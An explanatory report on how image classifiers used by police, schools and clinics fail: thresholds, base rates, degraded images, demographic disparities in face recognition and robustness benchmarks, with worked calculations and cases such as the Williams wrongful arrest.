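# Automatic classifiers that inform human decisions: how they fail and how people can oversee them

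## From image to label to decision

An automatic classifier is software that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of categories. Police forces, clinics and schools run classifiers on images and get a short label, such as "possible match", "refer this patient" or "gun". A person then decides what to do. Even if a classifier does very well in testing, most of these labels can be wrong in daily use, largely because real cases are rare and a small error rate across many other images can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

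Police use face recognition to identify people in photographs. According to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government guide, every force in England and Wales runs retrospective searches. After a crime, an operator compares a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera with stored custody photographs. At least 13 forces have also used live facial recognition, in which a camera scans people walking past and software checks each face against a watchlist.

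Medical screening programs take images of people who mostly feel well. A clinic might photograph the retina or X-ray the breast, and software then marks the patients who should see a specialist.

Some American schools have connected gun detectors to their existing security cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland reported in its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) that over 7,000 cameras were connected to its detection system, made by Omnilert. The Banner, a local news outlet, later reported that the state's inspector general for education had put the number at 9,500.

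### From the camera to the action

When a school camera captures a frame, its lens and sensor turn the scene into a grid of pixels. The later stages have to work without any detail that poor light, motion or compression removes at this point.

The software then finds the regions of the frame that might matter, such as a face or a hand holding something, and reduces each one to a list of numbers that summarizes its visual features. In face recognition this list is called a "template", and developers do not agree on what should go into one. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a US government evaluation of 203 algorithms, found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

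The software computes a score from these numbers. A gun detector's score expresses how strongly an object resembles a gun, and a face recognition score expresses how alike two faces are. Neither score is necessarily a probability, even when a screen shows it as a percentage. Each algorithm has its own scale. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) used a face matcher that scores pairs of photographs from −1 to 1, and counted 0.356 or more as a match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind the UK's Police National Database at thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90. These higher thresholds do not make the police software stricter, because the two scales are unrelated.

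The system uses a threshold to turn the score into a label. If the score for the object in the frame exceeds the threshold, the system reports "gun". Otherwise it reports nothing, and nobody learns how close the score was to the threshold.

The system next shows an alert to reviewers, the people who check a label before anyone acts on it. Omnilert's notifications can include video, an enlarged image of the suspected weapon and the status of the alert, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The company's monitoring staff look first and pass on the alerts they think need attention. School safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and they notify the police if they validate it.

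This chain includes two human checks, but reviewers sometimes accept a label that contradicts what they can see in the image (automation bias), and labels also reach people outside the chain. Baltimore County, for example, also sends alerts and cancellations to administrators "for awareness". In October 2025, armed police came to a high school there because of an alert that reviewers had already canceled.

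### Four outcomes and three rates

A label can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. When a system that detects guns flags an actual gun, the result is a true positive, and when it misses one, the result is a false negative. If it flags an umbrella as a gun, the result is a false positive, and if it doesn't flag the umbrella, the result is a true negative. In a clinic, a false positive means referring a healthy patient, and a false negative means sending a sick patient home.

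Three rates summarize these counts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the system reports: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the system reports anyway. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) gives the usual formula, FP / (FP + TN).
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of positive labels that are right: true positives divided by all positives, true and false.

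Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it labels positive. An officer or a doctor with a positive label needs to know how likely that label is to be correct, which is the positive predictive value. A tester cannot calculate this from the other two rates alone, because it also depends on how common real cases are among everything the system classifies.

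### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms. The National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off in face searches of a gallery (the database being searched) of about 180,000 images, most of them police custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the gallery and 3,914 for people who did not.

| Threshold | Searches that missed the person, when present | Searches that returned someone, when the person was absent |
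|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds another 7 people in every 100 and adds fewer than 3 false results per 100 searches. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than one more person per 100 but raises the share of false results twelvefold. The top row shows no false positives in 3,914 searches. That is a strong result, but police in England and Wales run thousands of searches a month, so an error rate too low for this test to detect could still produce errors.

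The same threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 2.7% overall, but it was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, and it was 9.9% for Black women. At 0.90, there were no false positives in any group, but the system found 98% of the Asian subjects who were present, 91% of the White subjects and 87% of the Black subjects.

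No single balance between false positives and false negatives is right for every use. The UK guide lets the police choose the balance according to operational circumstances. The consequences of each error depend on where the classifier is used. In a clinic, a false positive usually means another examination. At a school, it may mean officers with drawn guns, while a false negative may lead to a shooting.

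### Base rates

The base rate is the share of cases in which what the classifier is meant to detect is present. Suppose school cameras record 100,000 objects, 10 of which are guns, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 of the 10 guns and 0.1% of the 99,990 harmless objects, or about 100. Staff receive about 109 alerts, of which 9 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

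Overall accuracy does not show this. The classifier was right about 99.9% of the objects, but a broken one that never reported anything would have been right about 99.99%.

Now suppose poor images lower the sensitivity to 60% and raise the false positive rate to 0.3%. The system reports 6 guns and about 300 harmless objects, so only about 2% of alerts are right. The higher false positive rate causes most of this decline, even though it looks like the smaller change. If only the sensitivity had fallen, nearly 6% of alerts would still be right, compared with about 3% if only the false positive rate had risen.

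The general formula, with *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, is

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When the thing being detected is rare, the number of right alerts for each wrong one is roughly *b* times *s/f*. With a base rate *b* of one in 10,000, that is about 0.09 for good images, where *s/f* is 900, and 0.02 for poor images, where it is 200.

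The same classifier's positive results are much more reliable where the thing it detects is common. Suppose a clinic uses it, with the original 90% sensitivity and 0.1% false positive rate, on 100,000 patients, of whom 5,000 have the disease. It produces 4,500 correct referrals and 95 mistaken ones, so 98% are right. A real clinic might prefer to miss fewer patients, and accept a false positive rate of, say, 10% to reach 95% sensitivity. Then only a third of referrals are right (4,750 of 14,250), but the clinic may still consider this worthwhile.

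Live facial recognition resembles the gun example because few passers-by are on any watchlist. The UK guide reports that the software used by two forces has an 89% chance of identifying someone on the list. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, it puts the chance of wrongly flagging someone who is not on the list at 1 in 6,000 at worst. If 60,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on the list, the police can expect about 9 correct alerts and, at that worst-case rate, about 10 false ones. If only one person is on the list, they can still expect about 10 false alerts, with at most one correct alert.

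Baltimore County has something close to a field measurement. According to Matthews, the county's inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required a call to the police. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects led to a call. This rate is not quite a positive predictive value, because some forwarded alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A lawsuit's claim that over 99% of alerts were false positives treats all of those as errors. The figures also don't measure sensitivity, because a gun that the software misses generates no alert to count.

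### Comparing one face with one, or with millions

Face recognition software does two jobs. In one-to-one comparison, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or uses a passport gate. Its errors are the false match (two people taken for one) and the false non-match (one person taken for two). In one-to-many comparison, the software compares a probe image, the photograph of an unknown person, with every face in a gallery and returns a candidate list ranked by similarity.

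Merino and colleagues reconstruct such a search from the court documents in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Surveillance video of a theft yielded three stills of the suspect, which an assessment rated as poor quality. A still nonetheless went into a system that ran two commercial face recognition engines. The gallery they searched held about 49 million images, including current and expired Michigan driver's licenses, state ID photographs and arrest photographs. Each engine returned 243 candidates. An expired license photograph of Robert Williams ranked ninth on one list. His current license photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. An image analyst reviewed the candidates, noted several features that Williams and the suspect had in common, and selected Williams as the investigative lead.

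He was the wrong man. His arrest is one of at least nine documented US wrongful arrests that the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* ties to face recognition as of March 2026. The software scores pairs of images, so two pictures of one man, such as the two license photographs, can get very different scores.

The size of the gallery matters because a one-to-many search gives the software millions of chances to be wrong. Suppose that the false match rate is one in a million, which would be very good for unlocking a phone. Against 49 million images, one search should produce about

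$$49{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 49$$

false matches. To get down to one false match in every ten searches, the rate would have to be about one in 490 million.

The calculation treats the search as 49 million separate one-to-one comparisons, but NIST cautions that not every algorithm works that way. It also applies one average rate to everyone, although relatives and lookalikes match far more often than strangers. Identical twins alone make up about 0.4% of US births, according to the National Academies. Finally, the 49 matching images may show fewer than 49 people, because the gallery holds several photographs of some people.

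The rate of one in a million is also only an illustration. NIST calculated the rate needed for a gallery of 26.1 million mugshots. If only 1 in 400 searches for people not in it are to return anyone, the false match rate for a single comparison must be about 1 in 10 billion. The best algorithm of 2018 could run at that rate without a steep rise in misses. At the same rate, a gallery of 49 million would produce a false match in roughly 1 in 200 such searches. A very large gallery is therefore workable, but only with a very strict threshold and good photographs.

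### Lists that are never empty

Many police searches return a fixed number of the closest faces without applying a score threshold. The two lists of exactly 243 faces in the Williams case suggest this kind of setting.

Without a threshold, a search returns a fixed number of the closest faces in the gallery, whether or not the person is there. This works very well when the person is in the gallery. The software in the National Physical Laboratory's test, run without a threshold, put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) stresses that when the person is not in the gallery, any face returned must be a false positive, and NIST accordingly gives fixed-length searches a false positive rate of 100%. Calling a face from such a search a "possible match" therefore means only that it was among the closest available.

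Wrong matches are harder to spot in a larger gallery because, with more faces to choose from, the best wrong candidate resembles the probe more closely. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews studies in which the scores of wrong candidates rose as galleries grew, while the scores of right ones hardly changed.

There is still a reasonable case for the fixed list. NIST found thousands of searches in which the right person came first but with a low score, often because a photograph was old or poor. A threshold would have discarded those leads, which an investigator with time to look through the candidates may want. However, a reviewer given a fixed list may study all of it "fruitlessly", in NIST's word, with nothing on the screen to show that the right person is missing. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face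 Matching* (2026) describes thresholding the top score as the most direct way to tell whether the person is in the gallery, and reports a more accurate method.

How much the choice between a fixed-length list and a threshold matters depends on how often the person in the probe image is in the gallery, which the police seldom know. Suppose the person is in the gallery in 100 of 1,000 searches. Fixed-length lists return innocent people in all of the other 900 searches. The tested software, with a threshold of 0.80, returns innocent people in about 24 of those 900 and still finds 99 of the 100 people who are in the gallery. Those rates come from sharp photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which few surveillance cameras produce.

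## How blur, noise and poor lighting cause wrong labels

A degraded input is an image that has lost information through blur, noise, poor lighting, low resolution or compression. Stills from surveillance cameras often have several of these faults at once. People find it hard to judge by eye how much the faults matter, because classifiers correctly label some images that look ruined and mislabel others that look nearly normal. In a face search, the same blurred photograph can lead to a missed match or a match with the wrong person, depending on how the police have set up the search.

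### What each fault does to the pixels

In a grayscale image, each pixel usually has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A color image has three such values for each pixel.

Blur averages each pixel with its neighbors. If a row of pixels crosses a sharp edge, with the values 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255, averaging each pixel with the ones on either side gives 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255. The edge becomes more gradual but remains visible. A bright line one pixel wide (0, 0, 255, 0, 0) becomes 0, 85, 85, 85, 0, which is three times as wide and a third as bright. Small details therefore disappear long before large shapes do. In a photograph of the retina, a tiny bleed may be only a few pixels across, and blur can erase it while the blood vessels still look normal.

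Low resolution has a similar effect, because each pixel averages a larger area of the scene. Software can enlarge the image afterward, but the extra pixels contain no new detail.

Noise is random variation in pixel values. A camera sensor in effect counts particles of light, and the count fluctuates by roughly its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 particles varies by about 1%, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10%, so dark scenes look grainier. Brightening the picture afterward brightens the grain too. A classifier may respond to the grain as if it were texture on a real object.

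Poor lighting changes brightness and contrast. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* gives a simple formula for simulating this, in which *f* is the old value of a pixel and *g* the new one:

$$g = \min\{255,\ |\alpha f + \beta|\}$$

The number *α* scales the contrast and *β* shifts the brightness. If *β* is 100, pixels with values of 170 and 240 both become 255, and no later correction can separate them. Overexposed skin loses detail this way. Darkening usually does less damage. If *α* is 0.1, the number of possible values falls from 256 to 26, but light areas stay lighter than dark ones and the edges stay where they were.

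JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, discarding mostly the fine ones. Heavy compression leaves flat squares whose visible borders are edges that were not in the scene.

### How the damage reaches the label

In a neural network trained on images, the first layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into parts and whole objects. A weakened or false edge therefore affects everything computed from it. In a sharp image, a gun detector can use details such as a trigger guard or the opening of a barrel. If blur removes these details, the detector may have only a dark shape in a hand to work from, and a phone or an umbrella handle can produce the same shape. The detector may then raise a false alarm or miss a gun.

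Some degradation also makes the features of different images more alike. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites research on CLIP, a widely used image model, in which the differences between categories shrank as image quality fell. This makes it harder for the classifier to tell categories apart.

Face recognition has extra steps that can fail. The software must find the face, align it and resize it to a standard grid, often 112 by 112 pixels, before turning it into a template. If the face is too small or blurred to find, some systems reject the image. Others continue with a badly aligned face, and the template then reflects the bad alignment as well as the person.

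### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the best-known test of these effects, ImageNet-C, in 2019. They started from the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and applied 15 kinds of corruption:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
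- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each came in five severities, which made 75 damaged versions of the test set. To compare classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each one's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If *E* is the error rate of classifier *m* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^{m} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{m}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

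A classifier's corruption error is the sum of its five error rates on one corruption, divided by the sum of AlexNet's. If the classifier's error rates on motion blur add up to 2.0 and AlexNet's add up to 4.0, its corruption error for motion blur is 50%. The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

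The measure is useful for ranking classifiers, but a buyer should not rely on it alone. An average over 15 corruptions can hide a complete failure on one of them, such as the motion blur that a particular camera produces every night. A classifier that is very accurate on clean images can also score well even if it loses a lot of accuracy on corrupted ones.

### Why an image's appearance is a poor guide

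*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is a broader test of vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. It included 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, though the main results cover only nine. The test applied 42 kinds of degradation at three strengths, plus seven on-or-off changes such as turning the image upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of general image understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects.

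On MMBench, mild glass blur, which looks like a view through slightly frosted glass, lowered the models' accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average. Severe darkening, which cut brightness to a tenth, lowered it by 1.6 points. The 1.6-point figure may be too low, since a separate breakdown in the paper gives a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models. Those models still lost more accuracy (7.0 points) with mild glass blur.

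The largest losses came from resampling and geometric distortion. Enlarging an image sixfold caused a loss of 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. Severe elastic distortion, which warps an image as if it were printed on rubber, caused a loss of 23 to 29 points.

| Degradation | Points lost, Qwen3-VL models | Points lost, InternVL3.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold enlargement | 28.7 | 30.6 |
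| Severe elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Severe zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Severe pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| Severe shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 |
| Mild glass blur | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Severe glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Severe JPEG compression | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models cope well with noise and compression. This clearly holds for compression but less so for noise, which hurt the InternVL models' performance more than mild glass blur did. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, since the smallest and largest Qwen models suffered severe failures in the same share of settings, 3.8%.

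Stronger degradation sometimes did less harm than weaker degradation. Severe glass blur reduced accuracy less than mild glass blur for both families in the table. On MMBench, 30% of the combinations of model and degradation included at least one step where a stronger setting reduced accuracy less than a weaker one, and on MMMU-Pro 56% did. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because a difference of one question is enough to count.

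A likely reason is that most of these models cut an image into small square patches and turn each patch into numbers. Darkening changes all the pixels in a patch together and leaves their pattern intact. Glass blur moves pixels around within a small area, which scrambles the pattern in every patch, though a person looking at the whole picture may hardly notice. Saxena and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it.

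Turning images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting their colors lowered them by 10.1. Part of the drop from color inversion may not reflect real mistakes, because inversion changes the right answer to a question about the color of a car, and the benchmark kept the original answers.

These were general-purpose models answering multiple-choice questions, so the exact ranking of image faults may not apply to a gun detector or a screening program. But the results show that a reviewer cannot tell by looking at a still image whether it is good enough for the software. A police force or clinic would need to test its own classifier on the faults its cameras produce.

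### How much of the picture's value is lost

A vision-language model can answer some questions without any image, by guessing from the wording. Saxena and colleagues therefore also measured each model's accuracy with the image removed. They define relative corruption error as the share of the image's contribution that a degradation destroys:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{degraded}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%$$

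Here *A* is accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% with none, so the images contributed 48.2 points. Enlarging the images sixfold lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, or 63% of that contribution. The model still answered 60% of the questions correctly, but that figure overstates how well it used the enlarged images, because it scored 42.0% without any.

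Some comparisons depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of what images contribute to the score. Mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. But images help much less on MMMU-Pro, so the blur removed about 45% of their contribution there, compared with about 17% on MMBench.

A result above 100% means that the model did worse with the degraded image than with no image. This happened in two settings, both with Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro. Images raised that model's score by only 7.1 points, or about 38 questions, so a change in a few answers could have moved the result above 100%.

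### Compressed models

Developers often compress a model to run on a phone or a camera, for instance by storing each of its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. This might make the model more fragile. Erol compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters, on 100 images that both had labeled or described correctly. After moderate blur, each got 97 right. Erol found no significant difference between the models, but could easily have missed one with so few images.

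Erol also ran the 7-billion-parameter model without compression, and it got 97 images right both before and after the blur. Erol cautiously interprets this as evidence that 4-bit compression reduces robustness by 3 points, but the choice of images could also explain the difference. The test used only images that the compressed model got right before the blur, so its score could only stay the same or fall. The uncompressed model started with three errors, so it could offset new errors by correcting old ones. A fair comparison would need a larger set of images, chosen without regard to what either model got right.

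### Degraded faces: missed matches or wrong ones?

Maria Cuellar, Hon Kiu To and Arush Mehrotra used computer-generated faces in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, which let them degrade thousands of faces by exact amounts, one property at a time. They generated 50,000 faces, used other software to label them by race and sex, and removed images of children and images that caused processing errors.

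In each run, they drew a gallery of 167 faces and searched it with 167 probes, 83 showing people in the gallery and 84 showing people who were not. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution. In the most extreme case, they shrank a face to 1% of its original width and then enlarged it again. The matcher, an open-source model called ArcFace, returned every gallery face that passed a fixed threshold, if any did. They repeated the procedure 256 times.

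False negatives rose as the images got worse. Blur and low resolution had the strongest effects, while brightness and contrast mattered less. False positives mostly moved in the opposite direction: they were most common near the original quality and became rarer with heavy degradation. Low contrast and excessive brightness were partial exceptions, and could produce many false positives. At its highest, the false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest false negative rate. (In their discussion, Cuellar and colleagues write that both rates increase with degradation, but this contradicts their own results.)

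An earlier experiment seems to show the reverse. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) found that blur and low resolution increase false positives. They used MORPH, a collection of real mugshots, with each person's most recent photo as the probe and older ones in the gallery. With the heaviest blur, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first for more than 1% of women. When they shrank the probes from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28, this rose to more than 10%. For comparison, forensic guidance quoted by Merino and colleagues recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes alone.

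Both experiments used ArcFace, so the difference must come from something else, possibly the threshold, the size of the gallery or whether the search had to return a face.

Bhatta and colleagues found that blur lowers the scores between photographs of the same person, while the scores of the closest strangers hardly change. Whether this produces a false negative or a false positive depends on what the system does next. Suppose a sharp probe scores 0.75 against the right person, a blurred copy scores 0.35, and the closest stranger scores about 0.4 either way:

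| | Sharp probe | Blurred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the right person | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Score of the closest stranger | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Search with a threshold of 0.45 | Returns the right person | Returns nobody (false negative) |
| Search that always returns the top face | Returns the right person | Returns the stranger (false positive) |

Cuellar and colleagues used a threshold, so a low score usually meant no match. Bhatta and colleagues had no threshold and always took the top face, so the search returned a stranger whenever the stranger scored higher than the right person. Most of the conflict between their results arises because the same loss of similarity counts as a false negative in the first experiment and a false positive in the second.

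Gallery size probably has less influence on whether poor image quality raises or lowers false positives, although neither experiment varied the two together. A bigger gallery contains strangers who look more like the person being searched for. In a search that must return a face, a stranger will then outscore the right person at a milder level of blur. In a search with a threshold, more strangers will pass it at every level of quality. A large gallery therefore makes false positives more common in both kinds of search, but it doesn't explain why they fall with blur in one and rise in the other. People also find these closer lookalikes more convincing. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, witnesses were more likely to pick the wrong person, and more confident about it, when the face came from a larger gallery.

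If blur really does not change the similarity scores between different people's faces, false positives above a fixed threshold should stay level, but Cuellar and colleagues saw them fall. Their most extreme degradation was much harsher, and may have left so little of a face that it resembled nobody. They also used artificial faces. An experiment that ran the same real photographs through both kinds of search would settle the disagreement.

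Poor images produce more false positives in systems that always return candidates. Many police searches work this way because they have no threshold, so the finding that poor images produce few false positives does not apply to them.

Bhatta and colleagues searched only for people who were in the gallery, so their figures leave out false positives from searches for people absent from it. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) connects false arrests with such searches and proposes checking how the top candidate's other photographs rank. If the candidate is the right person, those photographs should also rank high. Blur might weaken this check, since it lowers the scores of all the right person's photographs.

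### What artificial faces leave out

The experiment by Cuellar and colleagues isolates one fault at a time, which is difficult to do with real photographs. But when the person being searched for was in the gallery, the probe was an altered copy of their gallery picture. A real suspect has aged since the license photograph, has a different expression and haircut, and was photographed with a different camera. The experiment therefore probably understates how often a search misses someone.

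The faces may also be less varied than real ones, which would inflate the number of false positives. The generator learned from photographs on Flickr, and Cuellar and colleagues chose a setting that keeps faces fairly close to the average. The small gallery, with only 167 faces, reduces the number of false positives. The search in the Williams case compared the probe with 49 million images, about 290,000 times as many, so the police cannot use the measured rate to predict how many false matches a search of that size would produce.

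Real stills also combine faults, which together may do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a person walking past a shop camera at night may be blurred, grainy and looking down. But the test was harsher than practice in one respect, because the software had to process every image, even when it could not find a face. Many real systems would have rejected the worst images.

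### Lighting, race and sex

Image degradation affects some groups more than others. Cuellar and colleagues found higher false positive rates for Black people, and particularly for Black women, under many conditions, while White men often had the lowest. These gaps narrowed as the images got worse. Asian and Black women also had more false negatives, but those gaps widened with degradation. Some of these comparisons relied on few faces. If the gallery matched US census proportions, as intended, it held only 10 to 15 Black women in each run, although the 256 repetitions drew different ones.

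In the experiment by Bhatta and colleagues, sex mattered much more than race. They measured how far apart the scores of the right person and the closest stranger lay, using a statistic called *d′*:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

Here *μ* is the mean of each group of scores and *σ* is its standard deviation, so a larger *d′* means that the software separates the two groups of scores more cleanly. With sharp photographs and galleries of equal size, *d′* was 9.6 for Black men, 8.4 for White men and 6.8 for both Black and White women. The women's scores were less well separated to begin with, and the women had more wrong matches when the images got worse.

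Black men did best here, although many studies report more false matches for them than for White men. Black men in MORPH get higher scores against strangers, so at a fixed threshold more strangers are wrongly accepted as matches. But they also get higher scores against their own photographs, and when a search takes the top-scoring face, whether it finds the right person depends on the gap between the two scores. An audit of a system with a threshold therefore cannot show which groups a search without one will misidentify most often.

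*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* reports that NIST found much larger demographic differences in false positives than in false negatives, in some cases by a factor of 10 or 100.

Lighting accounts for part of these differences. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared mugshots of Black and White women. Same-person scores were lower for the White women, many of whose faces were overexposed. In one large group of their photographs, 40% had at least a quarter of the skin pixels close to pure white. Keeping only pairs of photographs with a wider spread of brightness across the face shrank the gap between the two groups (again measured as *d′*) by 57.6% and improved both groups' average scores.

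This suggests that better lighting could make face recognition both fairer and more accurate, but the evidence is indirect. Pangelinan and colleagues selected 3,000 well-lit pairs from each group rather than photographing people again under better light. They also measured only same-person scores, which affect missed matches, so the high rate of false matches for Black women in other tests, the highest of any group, needs a separate explanation.

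Lighting can affect false matches too. The same group had earlier found that two photographs of different people are more likely to match if both are underexposed or both are overexposed, probably because both faces have lost the details that distinguish them. When one photograph is much darker than the other, false matches become less common and missed matches more common. An investigator who checks the brightness of only the probe, and not the gallery photograph, could therefore miss a lighting problem.

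### Good and bad photographs in NIST's tests

NIST tests commercial algorithms on photographs that their developers have never seen. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) found that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches using good mugshots against a database of 12 million people. Even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20%, some 200 times higher, on photographs from kiosks that resembled cash machines and were not designed for face recognition. Many of these photographs cut off part of the face or showed a head tilted steeply downward, so sharper focus would not have helped.

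Miss rates also depended heavily on the algorithm. They ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50% across algorithms and photographs, and only the most accurate algorithms did well on poor images.

In the evaluation, avoiding false positives on a large scale also led to misses. When Grother and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1 in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery returned anyone, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people who were in it. Raising the threshold further sharply increased the misses. Poor and outdated photographs had lowered the scores of some correct matches to the level of lookalikes and twins, so no threshold could completely separate the correct matches from the false ones.

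Algorithms have improved since then. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from NEC missed 0.15% of people at the same false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. In August 2026, the vendor IDEMIA announced that its errors on visa photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). That figure is the vendor's own, and it is relative, so a similar improvement on a miss rate of 20% would still leave 12%.

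The very low error rates in news reports and sales material usually come from tests on mugshots or similar portraits, taken by a photographer with the person facing the camera. A police force that searches with stills from shop cameras should expect error rates closer to those from the kiosks, and possibly higher.

### Training on degraded images

The most direct technical remedy is to blur, darken or add noise to some training images while keeping their labels. The network then learns to give the same answer for a clean image and a damaged one.

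Training on degraded images tends to help most with the faults that developers thought to include. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network trained on one kind of noise could do very badly on another, even though the two look similar to people. Training on simulated blur and noise may therefore give little protection against a scratched lens and heavy video compression. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding resampling, warping and flips to training, because those did the most damage in their tests, but they did not train a model to see how much this would help.

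Bhatta and colleagues tested three matchers. Two of them, AdaFace and MagFace, use training methods that take image quality into account, and both had shown promise in one-to-one comparison. But in one-to-many searches with blurred or low-resolution probes, they showed the same pattern of decline as the third, ArcFace.

Training on degraded images can also teach a classifier to rely on the wrong features. Suppose a developer blurs a retinal photograph so heavily that the only sign of disease disappears, but keeps the label "refer this patient". The network can then predict the label only from something else, such as the patient's apparent age or the type of camera. Developers should therefore avoid degrading training images so much that the evidence for the label disappears.

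### Adapting during use

Some methods adjust a classifier after installation. A common one recalculates the averages that a network uses to standardize its features from the new images instead of the training images. If a camera makes every picture dark, this can correct for much of the difference without new labels.

Adapting a classifier to the images it receives works best with a steady stream of similar images, so it suits a fixed school camera better than a single still from a theft. Methods that treat the classifier's own confident answers as correct can reinforce its mistakes. When guns are extremely rare, the incoming images also provide almost no examples of what a gun looks like on that camera. Because adaptation changes the classifier that was tested, its owner would have to measure its error rates again.

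Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has not helped with degraded images so far, and it cannot recover detail that an image does not contain. Saxena and colleagues tested versions of two Qwen models that write out their reasoning first. On MMBench, degradation lowered these versions' scores by an average of 1.8 and 3.0 points, compared with about 1.9 and 2.5 for the versions that answered directly. On MMMU-Pro the reasoning versions lost more than the direct ones, though they were also much more accurate to start with, so a larger drop was possible.

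### Restoring images, and inventing detail

Software can also try to repair the image before the classifier receives it, and some repairs are fairly safe. If an image is dark but no pixel has reached the limits of the brightness scale, brightening it recovers most of the original contrast. Sharpening can partly reverse a blur of known shape, but it also amplifies noise.

A technician who enlarges a small image to help the software can make its results worse. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, sixfold enlargement was the most harmful of all 133 settings on MMBench. Enlarging by half, the mildest setting, still lowered most models' scores by 2 to 4 points.

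Restoring an image with generative AI is riskier because it adds detail that the camera never recorded. If a program enlarges a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, it has to replace each original pixel with 4,096 new ones. A huge number of different faces would shrink back to the same 16 by 16 image, and the program outputs one that looks plausible given the faces in its training data. In 2020, users gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a tool of this kind from Duke University, and it produced the face of a white man.

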